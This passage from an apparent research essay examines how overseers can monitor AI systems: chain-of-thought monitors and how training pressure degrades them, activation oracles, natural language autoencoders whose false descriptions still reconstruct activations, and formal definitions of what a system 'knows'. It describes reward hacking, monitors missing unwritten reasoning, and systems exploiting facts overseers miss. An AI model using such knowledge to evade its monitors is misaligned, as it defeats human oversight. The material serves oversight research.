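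When training rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor but not for mutual information, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together. Their average correlation over short stretches of training was 0.84 in the coding task, 0.48 in maths and only 0.08 in the Lean task. An overseer could have used a falling estimate to detect the monitor's decline in coding, and probably in maths, but not in Lean.

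Anwar and colleagues then had GPT-5.4-mini score the final models' reasoning for coverage, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Training reward | Coding | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, satisfying the monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility scores were above 3.9 in every case, so they could not distinguish reasoning that helped the monitor from reasoning that did not. Coverage scores distinguish the two better but can also mislead. In maths, the reward for satisfying the monitor raised the judge's coverage score from 2.13 to 3.27, while the monitor's accuracy fell.

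A smaller experiment shows that a monitor's accuracy can depend heavily on its instructions. The monitor read a model's reasoning and predicted whether the model would solve simple equations, while training rewarded the model for being right when the monitor expected it to be wrong. Even with the reward for mutual information, the monitor wrongly rejected 80% of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning. After Anwar and colleagues added a line to the monitor's prompt about reasoning that seems incomplete, the same reward almost fully restored the monitor's accuracy. They trained the model separately against each prompt, so the difference doesn't come from the monitor alone. The result is still a good reason to treat one prompted monitor's score as a lower bound.

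### Stronger monitors

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a far more capable reasoning model during its training. GPT-4o-mini, an even weaker programmer, also caught a nontrivial amount of reward hacking, which means earning reward through flaws in how the reward is calculated. This suggests that more capable monitors catch more, but two monitors are too few to show how fast detection improves with capability, and the paper calls the work an initial experiment. The success of the weak monitors may matter more for oversight. A monitor doesn't need to be as capable as the model, because reading an account of a hack is much easier than finding the hack in code.

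More capacity and thinking time should reduce a monitor's elicitation error but may not narrow the information gap much, since a monitor could think for hours about "same approach as for the dates task" without learning what this model did with dates. If so, measured reach would rise with thinking time, then level off below the ideal monitor's reach until someone shows the monitor examples of the model's past behaviour.

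To measure this growth, experimenters would have to give every monitor the same reasoning and compare each one with the same baseline. Thinking time is easier to interpret than model size because a monitor allowed to think longer could also stop early, so its family contains the family of a monitor with less time. A larger model has no such relation to a smaller one, and with a fixed prompt it may do worse on some attributes.

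A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this as a growing concern for Anthropic's interpretability team, because models may do more of their thinking internally as they become more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In terms of V-information, the written reasoning is becoming less informative, and a stronger predictive family can make up for only part of the loss. Lindsey concludes that developing monitors that inspect activations directly is becoming more urgent.

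### Questions put to activations

People can't read raw activations, so an overseer may want to use a language model that answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) build such a model, which they call an activation oracle, by fine-tuning a copy of the model it reads. The oracle receives a question in ordinary language, with the activations inserted at reserved places in the prompt. On benchmarks in which an auditor must find what is unusual about a model, the oracles matched or outperformed the best earlier interpretability methods.

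If the oracle's weights are fixed, its answer depends only on the question, the activations and chance. By the data processing inequality, the answer then carries no more mutual information about any fact than the activations do. It can still carry far more usable information for a person, who can't interpret the activations directly. Some of that gain may come from the oracle's own inference, as in the domino example. Li and colleagues also had Ministral read the activations of Llama 3, a model from another family, and concluded that reading across families needs more work. An overseer may therefore have to use a copy of the suspect model as the oracle.

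An activation oracle's failure to report a fact is only weak evidence that the fact is missing from the activations, because an oracle, like a monitor, is just one of many possible readers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A probe on the same activations could provide an additional check.

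Oracles' answers can also be too vague to use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic for anyone to check. An answer that would fit almost any activation has close to zero V-information, even if it is true. The paper also notes that models without special training usually overstate their confidence when they put it into words, and it discusses how often repeated samples agree as a better guide to confidence. An overseer who wants a probability from an oracle would probably do better to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree than to ask the oracle how sure it is.

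### Descriptions without labels

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by using pairs of models. One model describes activations in words, and the other rebuilds the activations from the description. Training rewards the first model when the second rebuilds them accurately. Both models first train on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that produced each activation, which is enough to explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raises this to 60–80%.

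Explained variance is a form of R², so it is proportional to V-information by the earlier result for bell curves of fixed width. But it measures how much usable information the second model gets about the activation. An overseer wants to know how much a human reader gets about some fact, which nothing in the training measures. The Alignment Research Center objected to a similar proposal because the two models could develop a code.

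*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests a version of this worry on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one autoencoder normally and another from initial descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. For 1,000 texts, Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the claims in each autoencoder's descriptions with the original text.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
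| Variance explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were false or implausible. The training also made the first autoencoder's descriptions less truthful. One likely reason is that both kinds of description usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words account for most of the reconstruction. An autoencoder that began with only the paragraph about the last words explained 67% of the variance. The false claims might also be a code, following a pattern that the second model can learn.

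Training did remove some additions. When the researchers had Claude end every initial description by declaring that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps. A sentence that never changes gives the second model no information about the activation and takes up limited space. A false claim that varies with the activation can help reconstruction, so the same pressure doesn't remove it.

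These experiments used a small model and 20,000 documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 produced more truthful descriptions. Its claims were plausible 64% of the time for the theme of a text, 28% for a named person or thing, and 24% for a detail. It explained only 61% of the variance, less than the small autoencoders did, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how truthful the descriptions are. All of these rates compare descriptions with the text, because nobody has labels for the model's internal states.

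The false claims do more harm when the overseer doesn't know how common they are. Suppose a description mentions tampering in 90% of the vault's tampered cases and in 20% of the others. When the description mentions tampering, the probability of tampering is only one third. An overseer who knows this gains 0.145 bits from reading the description. An overseer who believes the description and gives tampering a probability of 0.9 loses 0.22 bits compared with not reading it.

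### Using a description as a lead

In audits, investigators mostly treat the descriptions as suggestions to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found faulty training data, in which someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in another language. The descriptions' reliability hardly matters in a case like this, because the investigators could check the data themselves. But they would not have known where to look without the descriptions, which saved them a long search.

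Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true, and a description's general theme is more reliable than its specifics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions to test whether they matched something the model used. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the references from rabbits to mice, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. This shows that the description was connected to the model's plan, but only loosely.

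Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for cases where Claude suspected that it was being tested but didn't say so. They had no true answers about what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers had made the test inputs more realistic. Descriptions that only reflected how artificial the text looked would pass both checks too. The results therefore support the tool but don't show that it detects the model's suspicion rather than the signs that might cause it.

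## Other definitions of knowledge under computational limits

V-information is defined using the best predictor in V, regardless of how long that predictor would take to find. Three other definitions treat computational limits differently, as the example of an encrypted record illustrates.

Suppose a sealed chip in the vault checks the camera in every situation and writes a 1,000-bit record into the AI system's memory. The record is a standard text with the date, followed by "tampered" or "safe". The chip encrypts each entire record with the same secret 256-bit key, which the system doesn't have. Tampering again occurs in 10% of situations, so a reader with the key would gain 0.469 bits.

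If V contains only what the guards can do, the record has no V-information about tampering. But if V contains every program fast enough to decrypt a record, one of those programs has the right key written into it, and the V-information is the full 0.469 bits. Finzi and colleagues make the same criticism of V-entropy, that it limits the computation used to run a predictor but not the computation used to find it.

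### Demski's three levels

Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks when they describe a model that takes a tampered camera into account. Demski asks how hard it could be to translate such knowledge into human terms. The answer depends on what counts as knowledge, and he distinguishes three levels, numbered by computational difficulty.

Level 3, the most demanding, is the broad notion of knowledge from the domino example, which includes everything one could infer from the system's activity. The encrypted record counts as knowledge at this level because it determines the answer.

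Level 2 covers only what a computationally close version of the system could report. Demski's example is a book that describes an unusually fast sorting algorithm. The book's owner knows the algorithm in a practical sense because they can look it up whenever they need it for a program, while someone with an encrypted copy does not.

At level 1, the system must also know what it knows. A person who believes that water consists of tiny demons but predicts its behaviour exactly as a chemist would arguably has the chemist's knowledge at level 2 but not at level 1. Demski argues that deception requires level 1, since a deceiver has to know that it could tell the truth. Preventing deception might therefore be easier than extracting everything a system knows, but Demski has no formal version of level 1.

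For level 2 he offers a provisional definition called L-knowledge. A program reads the system's execution trace, which is a full record of its computation in one situation, and outputs two bits. The first is whether the program can decide the fact in this situation. If it can, the second is the answer, which must be right in every situation where the program gives one. Let K be the program's length in bits and T its running time in steps. The system has L-knowledge of the fact in a given situation if the program decides it there and

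K + log₂ T < L.

The first bit lets the program abstain. Without it, the program would have to be right in every situation, so one robbery that left no trace in the system would mean that the system never knew about tampering. Judging the program only on the situation in question wouldn't work either, because one very short program always outputs "tampered" and another always outputs "safe". One of them is right in any single situation, so every fact would count as known.

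A program can still satisfy the definition by recognising one situation, giving the right answer there and abstaining everywhere else. Picking out one of N equally likely situations takes about log₂ N bits, so with 1,000 situations this strategy adds only about 10 bits to a very short program. Demski points out that every fact therefore counts as known once L is large enough, although the L required depends on how hard the situation is to recognise. If the program had to answer in at least a tenth of all situations, the strategy would take many more bits when there are many situations, but L-knowledge would then describe a distribution of situations instead of a single case.

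L-knowledge also gives no credit for partial knowledge, even to a program that is right 95% of the time. The overseer's flag in the earlier vault example was worth 0.140 bits, but it always left some doubt, so a program that relied on it would have to abstain every time. Demski mentions a relaxed version that accepts a fixed level of accuracy, but does not develop it.

### Running a translator and finding one

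To see how L-knowledge treats the encrypted record, suppose a program needs 1,000 bits of code to find and interpret a record in the trace, and another 3,000 bits to decrypt it. Suppose also that reading one record takes about a million (2²⁰) steps, with or without decryption.

| Program | K | log₂ T | K + log₂ T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an unencrypted record | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |
| Reads an encrypted record with the key built in | 4,256 | 20 | 4,276 |
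| Reads an encrypted record by trying every key | 4,000 | 276 | 4,276 |

Each bit of the key adds 1 to the total, whether the program stores that bit or doubles its running time by trying both values. The program with the key built in finishes almost at once and the one that tries every key would never finish, yet they count the same under L-knowledge. Trying every key would also work if the chip used a new key each time, because only the right key produces the standard text. In that case, V-information would be zero for any family of programs that must finish within a day.

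An overseer could exclude both programs by setting L below 4,276. That would also exclude every honest translator longer than that, and a program that translates a large network's internal terms into human ones may well be that long.

The sum K + log₂ T does indicate how long a blind search for the program would take. Leonid Levin's search method runs all programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, and reaches a program of length K and running time T after roughly 2^K × T steps, or 2 to the power of K + log₂ T. Even for the unencrypted record this is about 2¹⁰²⁰ steps, so blind search is hopeless. Training often does far better, because a partly correct translator already has a lower loss and can be improved gradually. This doesn't help with a good cipher, since a half-correct key decrypts nothing. Any search also needs labelled cases to recognise the right program.

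Demski accepts that a translator could be easy to run but intractable to find. Christiano was more hopeful. He suggested that if a system's knowledge includes only what it uses to lower its loss, the translator may not have to be much more complex than the part of the system that uses that knowledge, plus a term for the complexity of people's own model of the world. Training the system and its translator together might then not be much harder than training the system alone.

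If the system has the key and decrypts the encrypted record to choose a plan, the plain answer appears in its execution trace, where the 1,000-bit program can find it. Demski conjectures that, in general, a system whose plans depend on a fact has L-knowledge of it for a fairly low L. A proof would offer some protection against a system that exploits facts its overseers don't know. It would not cover a system that understands a burglary but ignores it because the burglary doesn't affect its reward.

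### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi and colleagues also count program length, but they add log loss to it, which gives credit for partial knowledge. They wanted to measure how much a learner with limited computation can extract from a dataset. One of their motivating examples is AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so by the standard measures the trained network contains almost no information, although its weights take up megabytes.

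Let X be a dataset, and let P be a program that can compute the probability of any possible dataset, and draw samples, within a time limit T. Write |P| for its length in bits. Among all such programs, let P* be the one with the smallest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the expected loss of P*. The earlier result on pseudorandom generators uses time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of a secure generator's output is close to constant, so an observer who can't break the generator has almost nothing to learn from its output.

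They illustrated the difference by training language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. With rule 15, whose patterns are periodic, the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was high and there was no epiplexity. With rule 54, whose patterns are complex but partly predictable, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high.

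Ten thousand of the chip's records contain 10 million bits. Without the key, these bits look random, with almost no structure. With the key, a program of a few thousand bits can predict everything except whether tampering occurred, which leaves a loss of about 4,690 bits.

Whether the records look random under this definition depends on how one models the key. If the key is random, as the seed is in the theorem about generators, no program can contain it and the records look random. If the key is fixed, the best program contains it, because adding 256 bits to the program reduces the loss by nearly 10 million bits.

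Finzi and colleagues argue that their time limit covers training as well as inference. This is true when the shortest way to describe a network is through the training run that produces it, because the program then has to repeat that run within the limit. But a key is short enough to write directly into the program, so in this case the formal definition, like V-information, does not count the computation needed to find it. They mention that one could allow only models that a given training procedure can reach, which would rule out the key.

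### What a loss curve measures

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method, based on prequential coding, records the loss on each new example before the network trains on it, then adds up how far these losses exceed the final network's loss. The total is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls linearly from 1 bit to 0.4 bits over 10,000 examples, the estimate is ½ × 0.6 × 10,000 = 3,000 bits. A network trained on the encrypted records would almost certainly never improve, so the estimate would be about zero, which describes a real observer better than the formal definition does.

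The area is only a heuristic, because it is the difference between two code lengths that are themselves upper bounds. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives it a stronger justification by proving that, apart from a correction term, the area is at least as large as a certain description length for the trained parameters.

The more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on samples from a teacher, which is usually a series of checkpoints from a model trained on the real data. Each step adds roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student to the code length, and the total is the length of an explicit code for the student. *Requential Coding* (2026) shows that the length of the actual code stays close to its expected value with high probability. Requential coding is typically two to ten times slower than the simpler method. The simpler method's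 estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that training a representation directly on epiplexity would require a differentiable signal that takes little compute, which neither method provides.

An overseer can't tell from epiplexity or time-bounded entropy whether a particular fact is accessible. Suppose each record in two vaults has two yes-or-no entries, one plain and one encrypted. In the first vault, the plain entry shows whether there was tampering and the encrypted entry shows whether a door is open. In the second vault, the tampering entry is encrypted and the door entry is plain. If the two events are independent and equally common, both sets of records have the same distribution, so their epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are equal at every time limit. Yet only the guards in the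 first vault can read whether there was tampering.

A single fact would also be hard to notice in such totals. More than 99% of the information in CIFAR-5M, a set of small images, was random for the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained. An observer with more computing power also does not always find more structure. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity first rose with computing power as the models learned more patterns. It then dropped abruptly once a model had enough to apply the rule step by step, probably because that method has a much shorter description.

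The conditional versions, S_T(Y|X) and H_T(Y|X), do have a target because they concern the best program for predicting Y from X, so estimating them again requires labels. The drop from H_T(Y) to H_T(Y|X) would resemble V-information with a penalty for the length of the predictor. With the sizes assumed above, a program needs 4,256 bits to read the encrypted records and saves 0.469 bits per case, so it saves more bits than it needs only if there are more than about 9,100 cases. For unencrypted records, the threshold is about 2,100. Whether tampering counted as reachable would therefore depend on the size of the dataset.

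Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply the loss-curve idea to labels for a chosen task. They want to know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already had or teaches it a new one. For n labelled examples, their measure is

EDL = (sum of the losses on each label before training on it) − n × (final loss on test data).

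Suppose the vault's system could already read its records and needed only 20 labelled cases to learn to report tampering. The excess description length (EDL) would be about 20 × 0.469 ≈ 9 bits, which suggests that training added very little. If the system couldn't decrypt the records, its loss would stay at 0.469 bits and the EDL would be near zero, as Donoway and colleagues show for random labels. A low EDL therefore suggests existing knowledge only when the final loss is also low. EDL depends on the initial weights and the training algorithm, so it reflects how many labels the search took, but not how much computation.

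### Trust instead of a score

Christiano's proposal in *Towards formalizing universality* is a criterion rather than a measure. An overseer meets it if someone would trust the overseer's beliefs over any beliefs they could attribute to the system. An overseer that meets it for every computation up to some level of complexity is "ascription universal" for those computations.

The overseer's own beliefs are its answers to questions. For the system, Christiano allows any "reasonable" way of attributing beliefs. For example, one could assume a chess program is trying to win and infer from its move which lines it thinks are good, or ask how a program's output would have differed if some fact had been different. The main restriction, as in the domino example, is that the attribution must not itself do the difficult reasoning it credits to the system.

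Write 𝔼¹ for the expectations of the overseer, 𝔼² for those attributed to the system, and 𝔼 for those of the person who has to decide whom to trust, such as the vault's owner. The overseer dominates the system, from the owner's point of view, if for every bounded quantity X

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)],

where Φ is, roughly, any simple piece of information about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the owner learns that the overseer gives tampering a probability of 0.1 and that the system's behaviour suggests 0.9. If the overseer dominates, the owner's own probability is 0.1, because the owner expects the overseer to have taken into account whatever the system noticed. An owner who moves to 0.5 thinks the system may know something the overseer missed, and the condition fails.

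Christiano doesn't require the overseer to be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact makes some of a person's other beliefs less accurate. Trust also depends on how a computation reaches its answer. If one program estimates a quantity carefully and another has the same number written into it, the owner may trust only the first. Christiano's definition can therefore exclude the program that recognises a single situation, which L-knowledge cannot do.

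Under this definition, the overseer doesn't have to read the encrypted record as long as the system can't. Attributing a belief about tampering to the system would require decrypting the record, so the difficult computation would be in the attribution rather than in the system. If the system has the key and uses the record to plan, its actions depend on whether there was tampering, and the overseer has to know about it too. What the overseer has to know also depends on what counts as part of the system. The chip knew about the tampering before it encrypted the record, so an overseer responsible for both the chip and the system has to match what the chip knew. Similarly, Christiano thinks that if a network has merely memorised the results of malicious planning, the overseer should be compared with the training process that did the planning as well as the finished network.

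The idealised version of the proposal puts no limit on search. The overseer might be the judge of a debate between perfect debaters. A perfect debater could state the 256-bit key, and the judge could check it by decrypting a record. In the practical version, the debaters are trained networks that can inspect the system's weights and activations, and they would have to find the key themselves. Christiano thinks none of the practical schemes he lists is plausibly universal without further mechanisms.

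The proposal would give the owner a strong guarantee. Suppose the overseer rewards each plan with its own estimate of the plan's value, and the system chooses the plan with the highest reward. If the overseer dominates the system, the owner also expects that plan to be the best available, whatever the system knew when it chose. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the owner's judgement. A clever plan could still mislead the overseer, though the owner would have no particular reason to expect it.

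A reader of the post pointed out that if the owner thinks of a random number, the overseer can't know it, so the equation fails for a harmless reason. The reader suggested requiring only that, once the owner has heard the overseer's answer about X, nothing else about the two sets of beliefs changes the owner's mind about X. Christiano gave a counterexample with two vaults. Only the owner knows which one holds the diamond, and only the overseer knows which one has the tampered camera. If asked whether the camera guarding the diamond has been tampered with, the overseer can give only a mixture of the two cases, but the owner could get the exact answer from the overseer's beliefs about each camera, so this condition fails too.

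### The four definitions side by side

| | V-information | L-knowledge | Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy | Ascription universality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cases or averages | Average over situations | Single cases, though the program must never be wrong elsewhere | Average over possible datasets | Every question, as one person judges it |
| Labels | Needed to measure it | Needed to find and check a program | Needed only for the conditional versions | Not needed |
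| Cost of search | Counted only if V excludes predictors nobody could find | Counted only as if search were blind | Counted in the estimates, but not for a short secret such as a key | Counted only in the practical version |
| Reasoning in steps | Covered if V includes the whole chain | Covered, with no overseer specified | Covered within the time limit | Covered by design |

Christiano developed universality for overseers who reason in steps, such as the teams in iterated amplification. He hopes that an idealised team of this kind would dominate any similar team with a budget smaller by some constant factor. Reasoning in steps also matters when a system improves its own methods. If one part designs a new way of reasoning, an overseer who understands that part's reasons can treat them as evidence and then examine the new method.

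Christiano's hope remains unproved, but there are theorems on the narrower question of what a judge can verify with far less computation than the debaters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) observes that work on debate has mostly studied this question. Such theorems don't depend on anyone trusting the judge's beliefs, but they leave out the unexplained hunches that universality also has to cover.

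Universality is also the only one of the four definitions that would protect an overseer against a danger nobody has thought of, because its condition applies to every quantity X. With V-information and L-knowledge, someone has to name the fact first. But no experiment could produce a score for universality. The owner could look for counterexamples, such as a fact that the system acted on and the overseer missed. Finding none would be weak evidence if the owner had no better way of noticing such facts than the overseer did.
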